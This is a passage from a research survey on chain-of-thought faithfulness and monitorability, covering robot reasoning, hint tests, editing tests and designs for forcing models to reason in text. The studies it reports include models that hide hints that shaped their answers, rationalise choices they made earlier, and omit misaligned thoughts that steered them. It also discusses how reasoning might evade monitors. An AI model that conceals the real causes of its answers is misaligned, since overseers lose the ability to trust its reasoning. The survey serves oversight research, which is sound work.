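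So the movement depends on the text to some degree. But the person could see the scene, so a remark about where the screwdriver was gave the robot information it lacked. The edits were also consistent with the original instruction. A stronger test would be to change "carrot" to "spoon" throughout the reasoning, leave the instruction unchanged, and see where the arm goes. That would resemble the test in Causal Self-Talk, which inserted a random room into the agent's report.

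### Does the robot need to write while it acts?

Higher success rates don't show that the robot uses the text it writes. Learning to write that the bowl is on the right might train the network to locate the bowl, just as learning to write captions improved the image classifiers of Mu and colleagues. In that case, the robot could stop writing and still keep the benefit.

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations for the gains. Reasoning might give the network better internal features. It might make learning easier, because turning "move right" into a movement is simpler than turning an image into a movement. Or the extra tokens might help just by giving the network more computation. The researchers designed training recipes to distinguish between these explanations and compared success rates on LIBERO, a simulated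 benchmark of manipulation tasks.

| Recipe | Explanation it tests | Result on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning before every movement | Any of the three | About 90% |
| Omit the reasoning from some training examples, and write none when acting | Better features | About 90% |
| Learn to write reasoning first, then learn movements | Better features | 5.4 points above no reasoning |
| Learn both at once, from separate examples | Better features | Smaller gain |
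| Supply reasoning during training, but don't train the model to write it | Easier learning | Smaller gain |
| Add meaningless tokens | More computation | No gain |

The second recipe, *reasoning dropout*, matters most here. A robot that wrote nothing while acting did about as well as one that wrote out its reasoning every time. For these tasks, then, the condition of CoT necessity fails: a suitably trained model can manage without the text. The tasks evidently don't call for the long serial computation that forces a language model to write things down. (The meaningless tokens can't test this, because they add computation in parallel and give the network no intermediate result to read back.)

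The results were less clear-cut on a real arm, where writing the reasoning gave the highest success rate. Having the text at run time may therefore help somewhat. Dropout helped less than learning to write reasoning first, whereas in simulation it helped more. Both methods still beat a model without reasoning.

Dropout trains a model to act when its text is missing, so its success rate without text doesn't show that a robot trained without dropout would do equally well if someone deleted its reasoning. Succeeding without text also doesn't show that a robot ignores text when it has it. The robot might act sensibly with no plan and still go to the wrong object when the plan names that object.

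However, there is a strong incentive to drop the text. Chen and colleagues report that a robot that writes its reasoning makes about one movement per second, while a robot that doesn't makes more than three. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) treats dependence on explicit text as brittle. It also uses dropout, but to let the policy act without writing first and to move the reasoning into hidden states. This may well produce a better robot, but it also lets the policy bypass the text, which a natural-language bottleneck is meant to prevent.

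### Does the text steer the robot?

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that runs on OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons in text. The model writes a short plan, then issues commands such as "pick" or "navigate" with the names of objects or places. Every movement requires one of these commands, so in that respect the text is a bottleneck by construction, but nothing forces the commands to match the plan. Occasionally the model explained how to carry out a feasible task and then stopped without trying. Lima and colleagues added a second language model to check the log for a genuine attempt and tell the first to continue if there hadn't been one.

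A robot that acts competently but ignores the text is harder to spot. In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a simulation with two identical cubes. They compared two ways of telling the robot which cube to lift, language and a short vector of numbers, which is how they propose to represent the robot's plan.

They trained one executor with a separate input for each kind of command, then switched on one input at a time, so that every command went to the same robot. They did this for three training runs and tested each on 40 new arrangements of the cubes. They measured *steer range*, which is how much more often the robot chooses a target when told to choose it than when told to choose the other one. A robot that ignores its commands scores zero. The table gives the steer range for each run, with 95% intervals in brackets, and how often the robot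 lifted any cube.

| | Plan vector | Choice written by an embodied chain-of-thought model | Instruction given directly to the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +0.70 [0.47, 0.90] | −0.05 [−0.30, 0.13] | +0.13 [−0.05, 0.35] |
| Run 2 | +0.48 [0.23, 0.73] | +0.03 [−0.05, 0.10] | +0.20 [0.03, 0.45] |
| Run 3 | +0.45 [0.18, 0.75] | +0.08 [0.03, 0.15] | +0.20 [0.03, 0.43] |
| Lifted a cube | 33% | 50% | 13% |

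The plan vector had an average steer range of +0.54, compared with +0.02 for the chain-of-thought model. The difference was clear in every run, at +0.75 [0.40, 1.13], +0.45 [0.20, 0.75] and +0.38 [0.13, 0.60]. Clumsiness can't explain this difference, because the robot lifted a cube more often with the chain-of-thought model than with the plan vector. When the researchers sent opposing commands by vector and by language at the same time, the robot followed the vector's command in choosing its target in all 240 trials.

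Another version fed the executor a numerical summary of the sentence, through the same kind of connection as the plan vector. The robot then lifted a cube only 6% of the time, too rarely to draw conclusions about steering.

These results don't show that language is a poor way to steer robots in general. The chain-of-thought model stayed frozen, so it never learned to work with this executor, and the errors could have come from either the choice it wrote or how the executor acted on it. In RT-H and in the robot of Zawalski and colleagues, by contrast, one network learned both to write the text and to act on it. The plan vector also had an advantage, because the researchers had designed its three numbers to make the chosen cube explicit, whereas a sentence has to distinguish two cubes that look the same. In a separate test, though, a vector learned from recorded arm movements steered the robot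 about as well as the hand-designed one.

### When a plan makes a difference

Cercola and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a robot might ignore a plan. If the executor can already tell from the image what to do, it gains nothing by learning to read the plan. They measure this with a redundancy score:

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here y is the decision, c is the information the executor already has, and m is the number of options. H(y | c) is the remaining uncertainty about the decision, which they estimate by training a simple classifier to predict y from c. If the choice is between two bowls and the classifier can only guess, H(y | c) is ln 2 and the score is 0, so the plan could supply all the information about which bowl to choose. If the classifier is always right and certain, the score is 1 and the plan adds no information about the choice.

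In a test of the idea, a simulated robot received instructions that didn't name the target, along with a plan vector that did. At first the plans in the training data came from the robot's own habits, and the redundancy score was 0.47. When the robot grasped a bowl, it obeyed commands for one bowl 90% of the time and commands for the other only 29% of the time, so it was evidently mostly following its habit. The steer range was 0.19 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.24).

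They then replaced the habitual demonstrations with pairs that showed the same scene once with each choice. The redundancy score fell to 0, and the robot obeyed 97% and 67% of the time. The steer range rose to 0.65 (interval 0.58 to 0.71). Mixing the two kinds of demonstration gave results in between. The direction of the effect is convincing, but none of the researchers' four effect-size predictions held. Connecting the plan to the robot also lowered its grasp rate by about 27 points, even when the plan was useful.

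Written reasoning for robots is probably often redundant in this sense, because the plan that Gemini writes for a scene usually follows from the image and the instruction. That would fit the finding that human edits helped so much on the hardest tasks, where the robot often misreads the scene by itself. If the plans are redundant, training a robot on demonstrations that pair the same scene and instruction with different plans might make it follow its written plan. Cercola and colleagues leave open whether their principle extends to other robots that reason before they act.

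## Testing whether a language model's chain of thought drives its answer

A robot's written plan can have no effect on its movements when the camera image is enough to choose them. Likewise, a language model's chain of thought can contain several paragraphs of sensible reasoning and still have no effect on the answer, if the prompt is enough to work it out. Researchers have tested for this since 2023 by editing the chain of thought, and by adding material to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether models mention it.

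### Editing what the model has written

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four edits to a model's chain of thought and illustrates them with the question "5! equals what?" The model writes that 5! is 1×2×3×4×5, that the product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120.

| Edit | Example | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
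| Cut the text short and ask for the answer | Keep only "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | The model needed the missing steps |
| Insert a mistake and let the model write the rest | "1x2x3x4x5 = 100" | The model follows its text |
| Paraphrase the beginning and let the model write the rest | "5! = 1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" | The exact wording carried extra information |
| Replace the text with dots | "… … …" | The model needed the content as well as the extra tokens |

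If the model still answers 120 after someone inserts "= 100", it probably didn't need that line. Paraphrasing, by contrast, keeps the text's ordinary meaning, so the answer should stay the same unless the model relies on a private code rather than the words' usual meanings.

Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of cutting the chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it varied a lot by task. The answer changed most often on AQuA and LogiQA, which test reasoning, and least often on ARC and OpenBookQA, which mostly test knowledge. Replacing the chain of thought with dots did not improve answers the way written reasoning did, so extra computation alone can't explain the benefit.

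Lanham and colleagues also found little sign that the wording carried a hidden message. If it had, a paraphrase that stopped halfway would have garbled the message, and the model would have had to start its reasoning again. Instead, the model reached its original answer more often as they paraphrased more of the text, since a longer paraphrase also gave it more of the original reasoning. The trend was flatter in the early steps of the longest AQuA and LogiQA samples, but even there any hidden message contributed little to accuracy.

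By these measures, larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. A commenter on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers' post about the work, worried that this result mixes faithfulness with task performance. A large model that can multiply five small numbers without writing anything will answer 120 however its written reasoning is changed, so the test mostly measures how easy the question is for that model.

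The same worry applies to a more recent test that examines one step at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts how often a model needs a given step to reach its answer, and how often a single step is enough alone. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74–88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Claude Opus needed at most 15% of its steps on every task, with an accuracy of 86–96%. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". But the tasks included judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, which a strong model can do with hardly any steps. A step can also be unnecessary because another one repeats it. If two lines both give a total of 42, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even if the model reads both.

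A bigger limitation of all these tests is that they can miss influences on the text itself. Even when a test shows that the answer depends on the text, something the text never mentions may have shaped what the model wrote. To detect such an influence, the experimenter has to know about it in advance.

### Planting an influence in the prompt

In one experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when the option in that position was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

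Those models wrote reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Later *reasoning models* learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, so their text could plausibly be more complete. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek mentioned such cues more often than seven ordinary models did, although the rates varied widely between cues. Chua and Evans also found that when a model produced both a response that mentioned the cue and one that didn't, the response without the mention was shorter 69–82% of the time, depending on the model. Training that favours short reasoning could therefore favour omissions.

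Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put an explicit hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, even though they would often have answered differently without it.

Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers also analyzed the model's internal computation. The model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out at 0.8, which led to 4. The analysis showed that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards to get the 0.8.

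More recent hint tests have given quite different rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models and counted only the responses that the hint had influenced. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier test. Grading the same responses with a different pipeline raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate to 97.6% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%. Because the rate varies this much with the test and the grading, it's hard to treat it as a fixed property of a model.

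We might also worry that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that consistently argues for "yes" both times has probably settled on "yes" first and found reasons afterwards. Across 15 models, the rate of such rationalisation ranged from almost zero to 13%.

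### Leaving out the hint while using the text

A model may depend on its chain of thought even if it doesn't mention the hint there. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. The model used the argument, although the text doesn't show that the argument came from the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests wrongly class such reasoning as unfaithful. To check, it replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots in responses that failed a hint test. If the answer changes, the model was using the text.

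So the same response can pass an editing test and fail a hint test. The text in this example leaves out the hint, so it is not fully faithful, but it is more than a rationalisation.

Text in the chain of thought can also affect a model's answer without the model later disclosing that influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the chain of thought and found that models then tended to avoid the name in their answers. When the inserted thought was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its influence 35.3% of the time and Qwen3-8B 14.2%. With blatantly misaligned thoughts, these rates fell to 5.1% and 1.0%. Someone who read only the model's later account of its answer would miss most of these influences, even though the inserted thoughts are visible in the chain of thought.

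### What if the model didn't need the text?

Hint tests are also weak because the model can usually copy the hinted answer without any reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) built their reply, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, around this point. In Bürger and colleagues' summary, they argued that earlier failures occurred on tasks where the model could reach its answer internally and write a justification afterwards. When a task requires too many sequential steps for that, the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor should be able to catch it. In their own experiments on such tasks, monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect.

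This is a good objection to drawing broad conclusions from hints. We learn little about a model that has to plan a long cyberattack from one that copies "C" from the prompt. But a model may need its text to solve a task and not to use the factor a monitor is looking for, as in the earlier example of the patient's age. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of necessity. The table applies them to that example, with a monitor that checks whether age affected the diagnosis.

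| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may be able to answer without a chain of thought | The diagnosis is easy, and the text justifies it afterwards |
| 1 | The model needs the text to reach the answer | It must convert laboratory values in writing, but can take account of age in one pass at the end |
| 2 | The model cannot apply the factor's influence separately from the text | Age subtly biases the written steps |
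| 3.m | The model must spend at least m consecutive passes mainly on the factor | It has to work through the implications of age over many tokens |

Each level includes the conditions of the ones before it. Even at Level 3.m, the words need not be about age, because a model could in principle write unrelated tokens while it works. Bürger and colleagues expect text to become monitorable at this level if m is large enough, unless training or some other pressure makes the reasoning misleading or illegible.

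### How often should the text mention a factor?

To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues needed a minimum rate at which a chain of thought ought to mention a factor. They start with a target answer, here the correct diagnosis, and an attribute such as the patient's sex. Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives the target answer when the prompt includes the attribute, and p₀ the rate when they remove the sentence that contains it. The model writes a chain of thought both times. The *excess fraction*, a quantity from epidemiology, is

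R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model gives the target answer 50% of the time with the attribute and 30% without it, then R = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.4. In 1,000 attempts with the attribute, the model gives the target answer 500 times. It could have done so about 300 times without the attribute, so the attribute must have contributed to at least 200 of the 500, or 40%.

The *articulation rate* is the share of target answers whose chain of thought actually uses the attribute in its reasoning. The monitorability score is

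min(1, articulation rate / R)

If 25 of the 500 chains of thought use the attribute, the articulation rate is 0.05 and the score is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. The influence appears in the text at most one-eighth as often as it should.

R is a lower bound because the attribute may also have influenced some of the 300 answers that the model could have reached anyway. The calculation can't identify which answers the attribute influenced, so the score applies to a large set of chains of thought, not to any single one. The score also relies on the assumption that an attribute with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention. Bürger and colleagues therefore require p₁ − p₀ to exceed 0.08. A smaller difference might mean only that the attribute changed a decision that was already close. For Level 1, the model's probability of giving the target answer directly must also be below 1%.

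A score below 1 is a failure, but a score of 1 doesn't show that the text is accurate. A model could get a perfect score by claiming that every attribute influenced its answer. The score has no penalty for false claims, because the experiment can't show that an attribute had no influence on a particular answer.

### Medical diagnoses with missing reasons

Bürger and colleagues needed tasks where models benefit from written reasoning and rarely succeed by guessing. They chose three: diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, diagnosing one of 48 diseases from an interview, and identifying which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competes in. They also repeated the hint test as a fourth task.

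A language model judged whether each chain of thought used the attribute. Restating the attribute did not count, because models often copy the patient's whole record before reasoning. The judge's labels matched human labels 93–95% of the time.

The main results come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the model needed its chain of thought, and a clinical attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence, so both scores were close to zero. On the interview task, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1. Scores for two other attributes, a family history of anaemia and the city that hosted the Olympics, were below 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. Bürger and colleagues also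 report failures for Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters.

On the hint task, the Level 0 score was below 1, as in earlier studies. There was no Level 1 score, because the model never needed its text to give the hinted answer. This supports the criticism of hints by Emmons and Jenner's group, but the thyroid results show that failures still occur without this weakness.

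Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model adjusts for sex only in the final pass, after reasoning about the laboratory values. They took chains of thought that the model had written without seeing a given attribute, such as sex, and found the point at which its answer settled. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning and its stored activations the same, and asked for the answer again. Sex now had only about 7% of its full effect, and "query on thyroxine" about 14%.

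Most of the attribute's influence therefore can't come at the end. The attribute has to be present while the model writes its reasoning, where it can affect the words and the activations behind them. This puts the failures at Level 2. A reader could also see some effects of the patient's sex in the text, such as more weight on one test result, without being able to tell what caused them.

This refutes the claim that any text a model needs is monitorable. It does not refute a narrower claim, because the experiments by Emmons and Jenner's group very probably tested Level 3.m, where the model had to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for. A plan to sabotage a project over many steps is probably closer to that case, while a slight bias in judging patients or job applicants is probably closer to the thyroid results. These are guesses, because Bürger and colleagues tested only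 harmless tasks. They call for others to measure how much text dangerous behaviour requires.

### Changing an agent's action through its reasoning

When an agent acts over many steps, experimenters can also edit its words or its hidden activations and see which edit changes its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. At each step it receives a complete map in text, writes its reasoning and chooses to move left, right, up or down. It has no memory of earlier steps.

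The *belief-action gap* of the title is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the agent chose, given what the agent appears to know. Okcu and colleagues use decoders on the agent's activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They infer how much it values each state from the moves it makes. For example, if going up is worth 3 on these estimates and the agent goes left, which is worth 2, the gap is 1.

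The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the agent wrote its reasoning. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the agent having a clearer idea of where it is. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the agent's moves in unfamiliar states after reasoning. In three failures the researchers describe, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the direction was blocked.

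To see when the agent makes its choice, Okcu and colleagues stopped it at many points in its reasoning and forced it to pick a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The first half of the text may still have helped determine the choice.

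The researchers then gave the agent the map from decision A and the beginning of its reasoning from decision B, where it had made a different move. The agent assigned an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to B's move and 0.13–0.17 to A's. This is a stronger test than most of the edits to robots' plans, because the inserted text conflicts with the information in the prompt. The agent could have ignored the text and used the map, but it mostly followed the text.

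In another experiment, the researchers added one sentence recommending the agent's second-choice move. They compared this with several edits to the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which a decoder could measure how firmly the agent had decided.

| Edit | Agent switches to the intended move, % |
|---|---|
| Sentence recommending the second choice, when the eventual move has a probability below 0.7 | 100 |
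| Same, probability 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| Same, probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| Same, probability 0.95 or above | 62.5 |
| Push the activations in a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6 |
| Push them in a random direction | 3.6 |
| Replace a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0 |
| Replace all the activations of the last 12 tokens | 20.8 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the recommendation mattered.

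This is good evidence that the agent's actions depend on its text, even late in its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how much words matter compared with hidden states. The added sentence names a move, whereas the researchers had to guess which changes to the activations would have that meaning. The activation edits also left the words in place, so the agent could still use everything it had written. Okcu and colleagues say the failed edits don't show that the hidden information goes unused. A sentence added by an experimenter may also have more influence than a typical sentence the agent writes itself.

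### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must include the important causes, and the reasoning must be sound enough to describe how those causes lead to the answer. Editing tests address the first two conditions, and hint tests mainly address the third. Passing one kind of test is therefore little evidence that a chain of thought meets the conditions that test doesn't cover.

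Nobody has an independent record of how a language model reached its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests measure only consistency. If a model gives the same answer after an edit, we know that its outputs agree, but we have to infer what happened inside it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) accepts that there is no gold standard, treats the metrics as proxies, and studies whether training a model to do better on one metric also improves its scores on others. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) take a harsher view in the title of their meta-evaluation, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, which uses cases with a known ground truth.

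Checking whether the written steps are valid is easier than testing whether they drive the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains had correct arithmetic and form but used the wrong quantities.

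Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on reasoning from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid chain of thought, yet it answered 82% of problems correctly at the levels of difficulty it had trained on. It solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, where always guessing zero would score about 15%. This fits the idea that the text matters when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without a chain of thought. They note that they measured validity, not faithfulness. Invalid text might accurately record faulty reasoning, and a valid proof might be a rationalisation.

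A monitor can fail for other reasons too. In one case from Li and colleagues' study of security flaws, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury of language models unanimously accepted this claim, but two human experts rejected it because the functions in the code all stop at the same null character. The jury's mistake is not evidence about whether the text reflected the model's computation.

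Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should name the property they tested, the material they examined and the links they assumed. The material matters because some developers release only a summary of the chain of thought. A summary can omit signs of doubt or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so a result about the original text may not apply to the summary.

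Such reporting would also make it easier to compare companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that developers mostly rely on private evaluations they design themselves, so outsiders have trouble reproducing the figures or comparing models across companies.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests will become less informative as models stop falling for hints. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, a method that could apply across models.

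For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes one guess without the explanation and another with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed.

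Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations from every model helped predictors, with gains of 11–37%. The result also held when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations from larger models helped more, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

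Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' own answers. For Qwen3-32B, even always predicting the model's most likely answer would give a gain of only 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so about two-thirds of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

An explanation might help predict a model's behavior just by being sensible, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in every family, which suggests that they contain some information unavailable to other models. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the predictive value therefore doesn't require special access to the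 model's computation.

Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. In the income task, however, explanations were misleading more often when education or occupation changed than when sex, race or age did, which suggests that models often struggle to describe how they use relevant facts.

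The gain measures how useful an explanation is for prediction, which is closer to monitorability than to faithfulness. A rationalisation could score well if the model tended to behave in line with it. The average is also weak evidence about rare, dangerous cases, and none of the 18 models had an obvious reason to mislead the predictors. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model that explains itself well in these tests would still do so if it had such a reason.

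## Removing the routes around the text

The models in the hint and diagnosis tests could reread the whole prompt while they answered, so anything in it could affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Several groups have tried to prevent this, some by controlling what the model can see when it answers, and others by changing what it learns from each answer or how much computation it can do between words.

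In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed *externalized reasoning oversight*, in which a language model is made to reason in text and that text is used to supervise it. For this to work, researchers need tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, so that reasoning they disapprove of can't go unnoticed. They also need models that pass these tests and an overseer that reads the reasoning and acts on it.

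The overseer can be an automated tool simpler than the model it watches. Before the model acts, the tool scans the text for signs of deception or power-seeking, and if it finds any, it blocks the action and raises an alarm. Developers could also train the model to reason in ways people approve of, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to disguise its reasoning.

Lanham had two early ideas for making models rely on their text. One was to give them fewer layers, so they could do less sequential computation before writing something down. The other was to have a second network predict the answer from the model's hidden state partway through its reasoning, and to train the model to make those predictions fail. This would penalize the model if it had already computed its answer by that point.

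### The cost of putting everything into words

Commenters on the proposal worried that readable reasoning would make models less capable. Many decisions are easier to make than to explain. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance but struggle to say which features identified it, and a model that has to write out every such judgement could perform worse than one that doesn't. One commenter added that AI systems have long been moving from parts that people can understand to networks trained end to end.

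The main reply was that reasoning in text should do little harm in mathematics and programming, where people already write out the steps, and that much valuable work resembles these fields. The reply came with the concession that having to explain itself would severely handicap a model controlling a fusion reactor. Robots are a milder case, though the one Chen and colleagues tested ran at less than a third of its normal speed when it wrote out its reasoning.

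Another objection was that rewarding correct conclusions encourages semantic drift, because a model can benefit from packing more information into each word than people do. Penalizing unusual text may preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

A third objection was that a model could cause harm it never thinks about. Suppose an agent plans a dam without considering the village downstream. Its reasoning contains nothing sinister, so the overseer would have to predict the flood without help from the text. Lanham accepted that other failures would remain and said the proposal targeted reasoning that people would disapprove of.

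One group of researchers suggested dividing the reasoning into steps that don't share the wider context. Lanham's July 2023 post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, presented an experiment of this kind alongside the tests that edit a chain of thought.

### Answering sub-questions separately

The experiment comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). For example, to answer whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two sub-questions, asking when each band formed. It answers each in a new context that contains the sub-question but not the original question, and gets 1996 and 2004. If a later sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into it. Finally, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions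 and answers, and chooses yes or no.

If the user adds "I think the answer is no", that remark isn't in the context when the model looks up the dates, so it can't bias them. The researchers call this method *factored decomposition*. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes and answers the sub-questions in a single context. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

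| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning, % | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer, points | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, which had a large effect even in a single context. Separating the contexts mattered more when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a single context, sub-questions made the model more susceptible to the suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did. With separate contexts, the loss fell to 9.2 points. Some of the remaining loss may come from the final step, where the model can see the suggestion again.

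Separation also removed much of the benefit of reasoning. An ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points over answering directly, while factored decomposition raised it by only 2.1. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense by itself, then repeated it without getting an answer. These results come from a 2023 model with no special training in decomposition, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether such training would reduce the loss in accuracy.

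### Predicting the answer from the text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the question from the final step as well. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought with a fixed maximum length, usually 50 to 150 tokens. It then predicts the answer with only this text as input. In a *Markovian* process, what happens next depends only on the current state, which here is the text.

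The probability of an answer has the same form as in the button game:

P(answer | question) = Σ u(text | question) × π(answer | text)

The same network writes the text (u) and reads it (π). As in RT-H, it processes the words from scratch when reading, so no activations carry over from the writing stage.

The training data contain the correct answers. The reward for a text is

R = ln π(correct answer | text) − ln π′(correct answer | text′)

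where π′ is a frozen copy of the original model and text′ is a chain of thought written by that copy. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen one gives it 0.15, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Unlike rewards that measure how informative a text is while leaving the prompt visible, this one pays nothing for an answer that the reader could get only from the question.

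For each question, the model writes several texts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. These texts all share the same frozen comparison, so it cancels out when training compares them. A second gradient improves the model as a reader of its own text. A third term penalises the model for writing differently from the original. This penalty matters because the writer and reader learn together, which is how the agents in the button game came to swap the meanings of their phrases.

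### One sum, with and without the question

One of the problems asks for the sum of fifteen numbers:

1 + 47 + 35 + 58 + 92 + 19 + 37 + 94 + 30 + 81 + 30 + 1 + 66 + 92 + 78

The trained model keeps a running total. Its last three steps are 525 + 66 = 591, 591 + 92 = 683 and 683 + 78 = 761, and it then gives 761 as its answer.

Suppose we change the 66 to 56 and carry the change forward. The last three steps become 525 + 56 = 581, 581 + 92 = 673 and 673 + 78 = 751, and the text now gives 751 as the answer.

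If the reader can see the question, it can either follow the text and answer 751 or notice that the question contains 66 and answer 761. Training that rewards correct answers somewhat encourages it to use the question when the text looks unreliable.

If the reader can't see the question, this text looks exactly like a correct solution to a different problem that contained 56. A competent reader will therefore answer 751, because nothing in the text indicates that the original number was 66.

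Not every edit has this effect. If we write "525 + 66 = 581" instead, a reader without the question can still catch the mistake, because 525 and 66 are both in the text. And if we change 66 to 56 but leave the final sentence alone, the reader can skip the working and copy 761. Hiding the question makes the answer depend on the text as a whole, but not necessarily on each step.

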